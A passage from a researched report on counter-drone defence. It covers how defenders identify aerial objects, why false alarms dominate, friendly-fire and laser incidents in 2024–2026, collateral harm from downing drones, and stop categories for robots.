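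Manufacturers could replace the accidental stop with a deliberate one, such as a command that lets authorised officials land a drone but not steer it. Anyone who stole the means to send the command could ground every drone of that model. That might be serious if hospitals relied on them, but less serious than if the thief could fly them. The command wouldn't work on home-made drones or on those whose owners had disabled it. It would be most useful against careless owners and against hijackers who had taken over an ordinary drone without changing its software.

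Making a drone's command link more resistant to jamming makes the owner's order to stop more likely to arrive. But adding onboard guidance lets the drone carry on without orders, so the owner could be as powerless to stop it as the police if its software doesn't give a stop command priority over its task.

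## Telling which machine to stop

Before anyone uses a gun, a net or a laser against an object in the air, somebody has to decide what it is. Since early 2024, soldiers, sailors and border officers have fired at an ally's drone, a partner agency's drone, what was probably a party balloon, and perhaps an airliner. In the same period, an armed drone flew into a US base without being stopped and killed three soldiers.

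### From a dot on a screen to a judgement

The Danish Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) reviewed its own handling of a wave of drone sightings in autumn 2025. The public summary, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), says a defender must be able to detect a drone, identify it, follow it, and decide whether to bring it down or send police to arrest the pilot. In practice, defenders often follow an object before they can identify it, because its path helps show what it is.

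Detection shows only that something is there. Radar picks up birds and balloons as well as drones. A radio sensor finds a drone by its transmissions, so it can miss one that is controlled through a cable or follows a stored route without transmitting. Microphones have a short range, and cameras need a clear view. Forsvarskommandoen concludes from Ukraine's experience that defenders need several kinds of sensor in one network.

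Tracking adds speed, height and direction, which can rule out some explanations. For example, an object moving steadily against the wind isn't a drifting balloon. But an observer who can't measure distance is easily fooled. An aeroplane flying straight towards someone seems to hover, then speed up as it passes.

Identification means establishing what kind of machine it is and whose it is. A good camera may be enough to show the kind, but finding out whose it is usually depends on cooperation, such as a transponder signal, a flight plan or a phone call to whoever might be flying.

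Defenders always have to guess a drone's intent. A drone circling a power station may be inspecting it for the owner or scouting it for an attack, and its track could look the same either way. Defenders have to base their guess on what the drone carries, where it is heading and what else is happening that day.

### What a broadcast identity adds

US rules require most drones to broadcast a radio signal called Remote ID while they fly. The signal includes an identifying number, the drone's position and height, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick it up, but only the FAA and the agencies it authorises can link the number to a registered owner. The FAA has enforced the rule since March 2024. Very light drones flown for fun and flights at certain approved sites are exempt.

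For police, the most useful part of the broadcast is probably the pilot's position, since it lets them walk over and ask the pilot to land. The broadcast also helps them rule out ordinary traffic. But it is self-reported, so a dishonest operator can falsify or omit it. A missing broadcast is also weak evidence of danger, because the drone may be exempt, home-made or faulty, or the object may not be a drone.

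### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,000 objects pass a protected site and five of them are dangerous. A detector flags 95% of the dangerous objects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then produces

0.95 × 5 = 4.75 real alarms and 0.05 × 995 = 49.75 false ones

or about 55 alarms, of which fewer than five are real. The chance that any given alarm is real is 4.75 / 54.5, or roughly 9%, even though the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of object. The false alarms dominate because there are so many more harmless objects for the detector to be wrong about.

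The result depends heavily on how common dangerous objects are:

| Dangerous objects per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The same equipment can therefore be trustworthy at the front in Ukraine but nearly useless by itself at a provincial airport. If five in every 1,000 objects are dangerous, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,900 harmless objects for 90% of its alarms to be real.

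A broadcast identity can help, though less than one might hope. Suppose all 1,000 objects are drones, and that 90% of the harmless ones broadcast properly but only 10% of the dangerous ones do. If the defender sets aside every alarm with a proper broadcast, about nine alarms remain and 46% of them are real. But if half the harmless objects are birds, balloons and aeroplanes, which don't carry Remote ID, the share falls to about 14%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the broadcast and the detector's errors are unrelated.)

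On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights after people reported drones. Police investigated for nine months and found no evidence to prove that the objects were drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). This doesn't rule out drones, but police did find another explanation for one prominent sighting. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026) reports that the witness had never seen a real drone. Police concluded that the large light in her colleague's phone video was a training aircraft and that the small zigzagging object was a reflection in the camera lens.

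Over the next two weeks, Danish military units sent in just under 200 reports of objects in the air. Forsvarskommandoen thinks several were drones, but very probably not all. One could have been a glider. Reports increased as the armed forces posted extra soldiers to watch the sky, which one would expect even if the number of drones had stayed the same.

The command also had no clear idea how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it couldn't judge how far the situation had worsened or tell which row of the table applied. Until 29 September it headed each report "drone incident", whether or not anyone had confirmed a drone. Anyone who read many of these reports would have become more confident that the next light was a drone, but the reports were not independent, because news of Copenhagen had primed everyone who was watching to expect drones.

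Trying to stop an object doesn't necessarily reveal what it is. At one Danish air base, soldiers jammed suspected drones over about six hours and fired a shotgun at one, but nobody found any wreckage. Jamming has no visible effect on either a hardened drone or a distant aeroplane, so the lack of an effect can't distinguish between them.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

The most disputed Danish case took place on 28 September 2025 at Borris, a military camp and firing range in western Jutland where Ukrainian trainees were staying. Soldiers had reported drones there on earlier nights. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) reports that one of those drones hovered 30 m up and shone a light on a building, and that soldiers fired nine shots at others and missed. On 28 September, soldiers fired 43 shots.

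Forsvarskommandoen gave a reassuring account of events in June 2026. At about 20:05, someone noticed a flying object, and a flight-tracking service showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 m. At about 20:15, people in several parts of the camp saw an object that witnesses put at 150 to 200 m. At about 20:20, when there was no relevant air traffic, soldiers shot at it on the duty officer's orders. The soldiers were experienced, the night was clear, and they had watched the target for about five minutes.

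Within a month, the Danish broadcaster TV 2 had found evidence against this. sUAS News' *'They just shot at a plane'* (2026) reports that a villager sent a message at 20:09 saying soldiers had just shot at a plane over the camp. Flight data showed a Widerøe Dash 8-400 airliner bound for Billund directly overhead between 20:06 and 20:07.

On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Peter Boysen, admitted that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08. The army worked this out from a soldier's video and the time of a phone call, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). The army had reached the same conclusion before November 2025 but then gave the time as 20:20 in what it published, and it does not explain why in its new account.

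Boysen maintains that the soldiers shot at what were probably drones, in a completely different direction from the airliner, and that they couldn't have hit the airliner anyway. Their bullets could reach a height of about 1,900 m, and the airliner came no closer than about 2,700 m. Accounts put its height at either 2,100 m or 2,800 m, both out of reach. The passengers were therefore probably safe, but what the soldiers were aiming at is much less certain than it seemed in June. The gap of more than ten minutes between the airliner and the shots had been one of the main reasons for ruling the airliner out.

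The soldiers' estimate of the object's height doesn't settle what it was, because size and distance are hard to separate in the dark. A Dash 8-400 is about 33 m long. Seen side-on from 2,700 m, it covers the same angle as a 2 m drone about 165 m away. Some witnesses said the object filled most or all of a rifle sight. If the sight showed at least three degrees of sky, an object 150 m away would have to be about 8 m or more across to fill it, so either the description or the height is probably wrong. Forsvarskommandoen lists equipment for measuring distance by day and night among its forces' needs.

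The tracking service had shown the airliner correctly. If the first part of the June timeline is right, somebody in the camp knew about the airliner a minute or two before the shooting. That information would have helped only if it reached the people with rifles and they could tell which light in the sky was the airliner.

### Firing on friends

A navy can check with its allies and still fire on a friendly drone. On 27 February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect shipping from Houthi attacks, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that the crew had first asked nearby allies about the drone. It was flying without a transponder signal that would have marked it as friendly. Both missiles missed, and the drone continued its mission.

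The crew had good reason to expect attackers, since Germany confirmed the downing of two hostile drones at about the same time. A high proportion of real threats makes most alarms true, but it doesn't protect a friendly aircraft that looks like a threat. The query could work only if someone who received it knew about the American flight and answered in time. Ships in the area were also operating under two separate commands, one European and one led by the United States.

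The two laser incidents in Texas in February 2026 involved agencies of the same government. In the first, near El Paso, officers from Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser that the US Army had lent them. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the troops stationed there were not authorised to shoot down drones in the area but had trained the CBP officers to use the laser.

Accounts differ about the target. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drug cartel's drone and said the threat had been "neutralized". In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed official said CBP had shot down an object it took for a cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a metallic party balloon. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that nothing was hit. The balloon seems the most likely target because several news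 organisations reported it, but the government hasn't published the evidence.

It was reasonable to suspect a drone there, because officials had told Congress that they detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 m of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, nearly 150 a day. That rate makes it likely that an object is a drone, but not that it is dangerous or belongs to a cartel.

The FAA's response had larger consequences. According to New York Times reporting cited in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026), the FAA had been assessing whether the laser could endanger other aircraft, and had warned the Pentagon that it would have to close the airspace if it didn't get enough time and information. CBP used the laser anyway. Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace around El Paso closed for ten days, but reopened it within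 hours. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The mayor said nobody had coordinated the closure with the city, the airport or the hospitals.

Just over two weeks later, on 26 February, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP. People who spoke to Versprille (*Pentagon laser shoots down Customs Border Patrol drone in Texas*) said the military hadn't realised this and hadn't coordinated the laser's use with the FAA beforehand. (One of them said the FAA learned of it on Wednesday the 25th, so the date is slightly uncertain.) A US official said CBP had flown the drone into the area without telling anyone. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time commercial flights were not affected.

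The missing communication was different in the two cases. Near El Paso, the FAA needed to know when and where CBP would use the laser so that it could keep aircraft clear. Advance notice would have prevented the sudden closure, but it wouldn't have identified a balloon, because people don't report releasing party balloons. Only a better look at the object could have identified it. At Fort Hancock, a shared list of government drone flights would probably have been enough. CBP knew whose drone it was and could have told the military, which had the weapon, in a phone call.

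Three senior Democrats in Congress blamed the second incident on the administration's "incompetence" and said it had sidestepped a bill to train drone operators and improve communication between the agencies. Duffy defended closing the airspace and said he didn't think poor communication had caused the problems at El Paso, but that is hard to reconcile with the account of the unfinished safety review. In June a congressman from New Mexico was still asking for a report on how the agencies had coordinated (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

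The Pentagon and the FAA agreed in March to test the laser's safety, and by September the military was using one at the border again. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that the military counted 11 drones shot down in less than two weeks. The reported drop in activity suggests that at least some of them belonged to people who noticed the losses. But the count doesn't show how many drones the military identified correctly. Based on the military's first description of CBP's drone in February, that drone could have been included in such a count too.

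### The drone that nobody assessed

Tower 22 is a small US base in Jordan, near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The explanation for why the drone wasn't stopped changed twice.

The next day, two officials said the crew might have confused the drone with an American one returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). A week later, The Intercept (2024) reported a preliminary military finding that nobody had detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for the radar.

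The Army's full investigation supports neither version. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, though the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew were watching a US drone finish its flight. About a minute later an unknown object appeared on their screen, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the US drone and kept their main camera on it. At 5:35 the attacking drone exploded.

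The radar detected the object, but the crew never properly assessed it. They do not seem to have mistaken it for the American drone. Some told investigators that they had seen two objects on their screens and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter. The radar didn't classify what it detected, so the crew had to, near the end of a 12-hour shift and while the American drone was drawing their attention. The militia may have timed the attack for that moment.

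The crew also had reason to take an unknown object more seriously than usual, because about 90 minutes earlier they had received a report that militias on social media were discussing a drone attack. A warning like that puts a base several rows further down the table. The base's second-in-command told the crew to stay vigilant, but investigators found confusion about who was responsible for what. The enlisted leader in charge of the shift and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

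Correct identification would have given people about four minutes to reach the bunkers, though it might not have stopped the drone. The base had only electronic defences, and higher commanders had turned down requests for a better radar and a system that could shoot drones down.

### When to stop checking

A defender's time to respond depends on how far away the object is when someone notices it. A drone flying at 50 m/s that appears on radar 12 km out arrives in four minutes. One flying at 25 m/s that a guard first sees at 1 km arrives in 40 seconds, barely enough time for one phone call.

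Checking takes time, and it can also let more dangerous objects through. Suppose the defender in the earlier example runs a second, independent check that is as good as the first, and acts only if both agree. The share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to about 64%, but the share of dangerous objects that get through doubles from 5% to nearly 10%. The gain is much smaller if both checks rely on people looking at lights in the dark.

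How sure a defender should be depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a wrong stop does harm W, a missed threat does harm L, and the stop would work, then acting is better on average when the probability p that the threat is real satisfies

p > W / (W + L)

At 9%, this holds only if a missed threat is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrong stop. A suspected explosive drone heading for a barracks easily meets that condition if a wrong stop would only destroy an empty drone. A suspected surveillance drone near an airport usually doesn't, especially if it might be an airliner.

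The formula applies separately to each action the defender could take. Sending everyone at Tower 22 to the bunkers would have meant some lost sleep, so it was worth doing even if the chance of an attack was well under 1%. Firing a missile requires much more confidence. The crew could have ordered everyone to the bunkers first and kept trying to identify the object while people ran. Frequent false alarms would eventually make people slower to respond, but one false alarm is acceptable at a base that has just received a warning of a drone attack.

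Defenders can also do some of the checking before anything appears. If agencies share their flight schedules and agree who will answer queries, the person at the weapon can rule out a friendly drone in seconds. Denmark is building a command system that will combine data from all its sensors into one picture. That should help with objects the sensors can identify, but soldiers will still have to match the object on the screen to one of the lights they see in the sky.

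## Harm caused by stopping a drone

Stopping a drone can cause harm even when the defender has identified it correctly. A jammed strike drone may fly into another country, counter-drone equipment may interfere with an airliner, and a drone that is shot down will fall on whatever is below it. Harm to people or things other than the machine being stopped is called collateral harm.

### Strike drones in the wrong country

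In spring 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports, Primorsk and Ust-Luga. Their route runs close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, and Russia protects the area partly by jamming and spoofing satellite navigation. Some of the drones ended up across the border.

A Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted it during an attack on Primorsk, and Lithuania's radars never detected it, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia and exploded. It damaged the chimney but hurt nobody and did not interrupt the electricity supply. Four more drones came down in Finland in March and April.

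On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and reached an oil store at Rezekne, about 40 km from the border, where they damaged four empty tanks. Höller reported in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) that Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they couldn't guarantee the safety of civilians and infrastructure. But the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said such drones must be shot down. He resigned three days after the strike, and the prime minister resigned soon after. An army inquiry later found some shortcomings but led to no punishments, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026).

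The alarms also did harm. Schools in Rezekne closed, and an alert on 19 May disrupted trains and schools near the Latvian border. On 15 May Helsinki Airport stopped operating for several hours because of a suspected drone. The Finnish armed forces later said nothing had entered the country's airspace, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

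Estonia has published the most complete count. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that 39 drones crossed into the country on 12 days and six of them fell there. The true number may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 m only intermittently. In August, for example, somebody found wreckage near Aakre, and the authorities still don't know when that drone arrived.

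Latvia's armed forces think that a stray drone they detected on 1 November was probably a Russian Geran rather than a Ukrainian drone, according to Teige (2026) in *Latvia Explains the Drone Blast*.

### Drift or deliberate redirection

Officials in all four countries mostly blamed Russia, but that does not establish whether Russia meant the drones to cross the border. The drones may have drifted across after losing or miscalculating their position while Russia was defending its ports, or Russia may have steered them into its neighbours on purpose.

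Ukraine has offered both explanations. After the first crashes in Finland, it apologised and pointed to disrupted navigation. On 31 March its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said intelligence showed that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones in every case, to use the incidents for propaganda (Euromaidan Press' *The drones that crossed into Finland weren’t lost* (2026)). He made the same accusation after Rezekne. Höller called this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. But Sybiha did not publish the intelligence, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in its neighbours blaming Russia for damage done by Ukrainian drones.

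Finland has made the clearest finding. Its police and border guard worked with the Ukrainian authorities and traced the drones' routes over the Gulf of Finland. In September they concluded that strong jamming, combined with the weather, had thrown all four off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). Prosecutors found no grounds to pursue anyone and closed the cases. The finding fits drift better than deliberate redirection, because jamming only deprives a drone of its position. Anyone who wanted to send a jammed drone to Finland would have had to rely on the wind. The finding covers only four drones, and it doesn't rule out that Russia welcomed the result.

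Estonian prosecutors couldn't establish where the Auvere drone came from because the collision and explosion had destroyed so much of it, but they found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). In December, the defence minister, Martin Herem, nevertheless included it in his count of Ukrainian drones. That is probably right, but it is an inference from the attack on Russia that night.

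Herem listed mistakes in setting the drones' routes as a possible cause, alongside Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. He saw no reason to doubt that Ukraine was avoiding Estonian airspace, since it had sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets and only 39 had entered. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. That is decent evidence that Ukraine wasn't using Estonia as a short cut, but very weak evidence about Russia's intentions, because a few drones would be enough for a propaganda campaign.

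There is an official finding of interference for the Finnish drones, but nobody has shown publicly that Russia chose where any of the drones would land. Whether it did makes little difference to the people below. A defender who jams near a border also has little reason to consider the risk to people on the other side.

### Shooting down the strays

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty destroyed one of the drones over Estonia. Hallam (2026) reported in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that the military had followed the drone before it crossed the border at about noon. The jet, already in the air on a training flight, fired a single missile at 12:14. The Estonian military said the drone was shot down to limit the effect on civilians and infrastructure, the same reason Latvia had given 12 days earlier for not shooting.

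Both decisions can be reasonable. The danger from wreckage depends mostly on how many people are underneath. Suppose that falling pieces would kill anyone outdoors within a total area of 100 square metres. Over countryside with 20 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.002

Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre it is 0.2, a hundred times as many. Both figures are lower in practice because most people are indoors. A defender who tracks a drone from before it reaches the border can choose to bring it down over forest or farmland, but one who first notices it over a town has only two bad options.

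Defenders also can't choose precisely where a drone will land. A picture in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) shows a target drone built to resemble a Shahed losing height in a long glide after an interceptor hit it at a NATO trial in Latvia in November 2026. If a damaged drone moves forward 5 m for every metre it drops, one hit at an altitude of 1,000 m lands 5 km away. An uncontrolled glide may also curve, so the defender can't count on the drone landing in an empty field 5 km ahead.

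On 8 June NATO fighters shot down another drone, this time near Rezekne. The authorities stopped looking for the wreckage almost at once without finding any, according to nra.lv's *Latvijā notriektā drona liktenis paliek nezināms; dienesti pārtrauc meklēt atlūzas* (2026). LA.LV's *Atrasti ar Rēzeknes novadā notriekto dronu iespējami saistīti “priekšmetu fragmenti”* (2026) reported that possible fragments turned up the following Sunday. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but for most of a week the authorities didn't know what had landed or where.

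Estonia could do more of this itself because it has weapons that can destroy drones, but Herem said that keeping them ready day and night in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people serving all year.

### Interference with aircraft

On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts when no other aircraft was close, and some broke off their landings. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment, and that the FAA had warned both of them about the risk of interference.

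An airliner's collision-avoidance system exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. If it calculates that another aircraft is getting dangerously close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots train to obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has instructed otherwise, because they may have only seconds. A false alert can therefore move an aircraft out of its planned path and towards other traffic.

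Breaking off a landing is a routine manoeuvre, and the alerts in Washington did not lead to a crash. But the airspace there is crowded, and an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport a month earlier, killing 67 people. Repeated false alerts could also make pilots slower to obey a real one. The tests did not stop a hostile drone, so they had no benefit that day to offset the risk.

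Disrupting satellite navigation affects even more bystanders, because every receiver in range depends on the same weak signals. In spring 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month after GPS interference made two of its aircraft turn back. Landing at Tartu depended on GPS at the time. Airliners can normally navigate by other means, so losing the satellite signal usually causes delay and extra work. Spoofing is more worrying, since the crew may not notice at first that their displayed position is wrong.

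Airports would benefit from knowing how much radio emission from counter-drone equipment they can tolerate. The FAA and TSA ran tests at Eglin in July 2026 partly to find this out. Chen (2026), in *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment*, says the work brought the FAA's researchers closer to setting a threshold, but they have not set one yet. The researchers are also cataloguing manufacturers' systems by risk and have agreed on a standard way for the two agencies to share test data.

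A threshold would let an airport reject a jammer before anyone switches it on near a runway. Measurements alone can't determine where to set the threshold, because somebody has to decide how much interference is acceptable. This is presumably why Chen's title mentions "risk appetite". A loose limit would allow occasional interference but stop more drones, while a very strict one might rule out every jammer strong enough to be useful. A limit also helps only if people follow it, and by Cruz's account, the agencies in Washington went ahead after they had been warned.

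### Debris and live explosives

The best-documented casualties from interception debris in 2026 were in the Middle East. On 1 April, air defences in the United Arab Emirates intercepted an Iranian drone, and the debris killed a Bangladeshi man on a farm in Fujairah, according to Balasubramanian (2026) in the Khaleej Times. In September, the Saudi civil defence said pieces of an intercepted Houthi drone had killed a Yemeni man and injured two other people in Taif province (paNOW, *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1*, 2026). The debris also damaged buildings and vehicles.

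Other cases involve missiles, whose debris is often heavier. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, attributes two deaths in Abu Dhabi on 26 March to debris from a missile that air defences had reportedly intercepted. On 3 April, debris injured 12 people at Ajban after defenders had intercepted both missiles and drones, so it could have come from either. The operators of the Habshan gas facilities suspended work the same day because debris had caused a fire, according to a report in the Airwars archive.

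Casualty totals are much less certain than individual cases. Balasubramanian put the UAE's deaths since the start of the war at 12 and said that falling debris after interceptions had caused most of them. But accounts of the first days conflict. Khaleej Times' *UAE updates Iranian attack figures* (2026) attributed three deaths and 58 injuries to falling debris. A radio news item, *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles 541 drones*, attributed the same casualties to 35 drones that had got past the defences. Both cited the defence ministry. A drone that crashes and one that was shot down can leave similar wreckage, so "most" could be wrong. A government may also prefer to report successful interceptions with unlucky debris rather than drones that got through.

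A drone's explosive payload can remain dangerous after the drone has stopped flying. All four of the drones in Finland carried a few kilograms of explosives, and only one exploded, when it hit trees. Specialists destroyed the other three in controlled detonations, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). Four drones of a single type are too few to show how often a drone on the ground is still dangerous.

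A fallen drone may lie unnoticed, and a farmer or a child could reach it long before a bomb disposal team does. In June an Estonian found a drone with its warhead in a field, where it had probably lain since the beginning of the month (24 Канал, *В Естонії в полі знайшли дрон з бойовою частиною*, 2026). In October people in Latvia's Alūksne district found wreckage six days after the drone had apparently entered the country (Костенко, *У Латвії виявили уламки військового дрона*, 2026).

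Disposing of a downed drone is also dangerous. On 18 July 2026 Sergeant Michael Swinton, an air defence soldier at Erbil Air Base in Iraq, died there during a controlled detonation of explosives from a downed Iranian drone. The drone had killed no one in flight. Ynetnews' *US identifies soldier killed in Iranian drone detonation in Iraq* (2026) reports that a second service member suffered minor injuries and that the military was still investigating.

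*Downed drones could still threaten lives, EU Defence Agency warns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the European Defence Agency's warning that explosives on a downed drone may remain active and that chemical or radioactive substances may leak. The agency, which coordinates military cooperation in the EU, ran an exercise on this problem at the Santa Margarida camp in Portugal. Specialists worked through increasingly complex scenarios in which a hostile drone had come down on a military site or civilian infrastructure. They had to assess the danger, make the device safe, and save parts and evidence that could show who was responsible.

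Those aims can conflict, because blowing up a warhead where it lies keeps people away from it but may destroy the parts that would identify the sender. Finland identified its drones anyway, but the explosion at Auvere left too little for identification. The tabletop exercise tested plans, not how fast a team could clear a real site. The agency plans virtual wargames for 2027 and live trials for 2028.

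### What defenders do to limit the harm

Turkey gave an unusually full account of how it shot down an unidentified drone on 15 December 2025. It sent F-16s to find and follow the drone, which had come in from the Black Sea. The drone was small and hard to see on radar, and its height and speed were difficult to measure, so the forces combined radar, cameras, electronic sensors and early-warning aircraft or stations before acting (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*). The defense ministry said it had taken civilian air traffic into account and used the most cautious method available.

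The ministry did not say where the drone was shot down or with what weapon. People in Elmadağ, about 30 km east of Ankara, said they heard an explosion in the air that evening. If that was the drone, it had flown a long way inland before anyone shot it down. The forces may have needed that time to check the drone properly and find a safe place to bring it down, or they may have had trouble tracking it. The ministry, which was judging its own performance, denied that the incident had exposed any weakness.

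The drone apparently broke into very small pieces over a wide area. Small pieces usually do less damage when they land, though more of them may land near people. They also make it harder to find out whose drone it was.

In the United States, the main effort has been to keep lasers away from aircraft. On 7 and 8 March 2026, after the Texas incidents, officials from several agencies tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, at the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials said it did no damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to test whether the safety system would stop the laser from firing. The system detected the aircraft's signals and stopped it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

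The most convincing result was unplanned. At one point the laser shut itself off, and the testers eventually worked out that it had detected an airliner miles from the range, approaching an airport in Albuquerque. The aircraft wasn't part of the test, so the system passed a trial that its operators couldn't have prepared for. It also stopped when it didn't need to, which is the right way for a laser to fail around airliners but could be a problem when an armed drone is approaching.

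The test doesn't cover every risk. Testing on a fuselage can show whether the beam damages metal, but not whether it would dazzle a pilot. A shut-off that relies on signals from aircraft will miss an aircraft that sends none, unless another sensor detects it. The shut-off protects other aircraft from the beam, but the falling drone can still hit people below.

In April the Pentagon and the FAA announced a safety agreement and promised to keep coordinating. The FAA said its assessment had found no increased risk to the flying public. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would use the agreement's framework "from the start" for any counter-drone system in the country. That is an improvement on February, when the FAA had to close airspace at short notice. But the task force declined to release the agreement, so outsiders can't check what conditions it puts on the laser's use.

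### Compared with letting the drone continue

The harm from stopping a drone matters only in comparison with what the drone would otherwise have done. The UAE's figures allow a rough comparison for armed drones. According to Aletihad, by 9 March 2026 the country had detected 1,440 Iranian drones. It had intercepted 1,359 of them, and the other 81 had fallen on its territory. It had also destroyed 233 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles, for a total of 1,600 interceptions. The attacks had killed four people.

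Since the accounts conflict, suppose that debris killed three of the four and a drone that got through killed one. The deaths per event are then

3 / 1,600 ≈ 0.2% for each interception and 1 / 81 ≈ 1.2% for each drone that got through

so a drone that got through was more than six times as deadly as an interception. If drones that got through caused all four deaths, interception looks better still. It looks worse only if debris caused every one of them. Even then, 81 drones without a death would be quite compatible with a true rate of 3% each, because a run that lucky would happen about 8% of the time.

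The comparison probably understates the case for shooting drones down. Defenders with limited ammunition may ignore drones heading for empty desert. If so, the 81 that got through were less dangerous than the 1,359 that were intercepted would have been. However, the count leaves out anyone hurt later by an unexploded warhead. Breaking Defense analysed the first ten weeks of the war and concluded that missile defences had generally been effective in limiting casualties.

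Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 23 ballistic missiles, 56 UAVs* (2026) reports that by 4 April the UAE had engaged 2,662 missiles and drones, and 13 people had died. Even if debris had killed all 13, that would be one death for about every 205 engagements. If deaths are all that counts, a defender in similar conditions should therefore shoot at a drone expected to kill more than one person per 205 such flights, as an attack drone aimed at a city easily would.

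Whether to shoot down a stray drone over the Baltic countryside is a harder decision. The drone is armed, but it isn't aimed at anything nearby and will probably come down in a forest or a lake. At Rezekne, the Latvian forces let the drones continue, and the damage was limited to four empty tanks and some burnt ground. The same decision would have looked terrible if the tanks had been full or the drones had hit a block of flats, and the forces couldn't have known the outcome in advance. When a jet is already in position, as in Estonia, shooting early over empty land is probably better.

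Stopping most civilian drones is more dangerous than letting them fly. A hobbyist's camera drone over a stadium will most likely leave without hurting anyone. There is a small chance that it falls on its own, but shooting it down would almost certainly make it fall, and jamming it could too. Unless there is some sign that the drone carries a weapon, it is usually safer for the police to watch it and look for the pilot.

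## Safe stops for driverless cars and walking robots

Whether a stopped machine is safe depends on its surroundings as well as its design, and those surroundings can change after it stops. A driverless car, unlike a drone in flight, is already on the ground, so it is easy to stop safely in an empty car park. But on a motorway at night, other drivers could hit a stationary car, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than it was while moving.

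### Three kinds of stop

Factory engineers have long distinguished three ways to stop a machine. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, numbers them from 0 to 2.

| Stop category | What happens | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A welding arm's controller fails, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints |
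| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | An arm swinging a car door slows down along its planned path, stops and switches off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on | An arm that works beside people pauses when someone reaches in, holds its position and later resumes |

A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, but nothing controls the movement once the power is gone. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it relies on the motors and controller working for the last second or so. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which makes it easy to resume work, but a fault could set the machine moving while someone is leaning over it. Category 2 can't be used for an emergency stop, which has to end with the power off.

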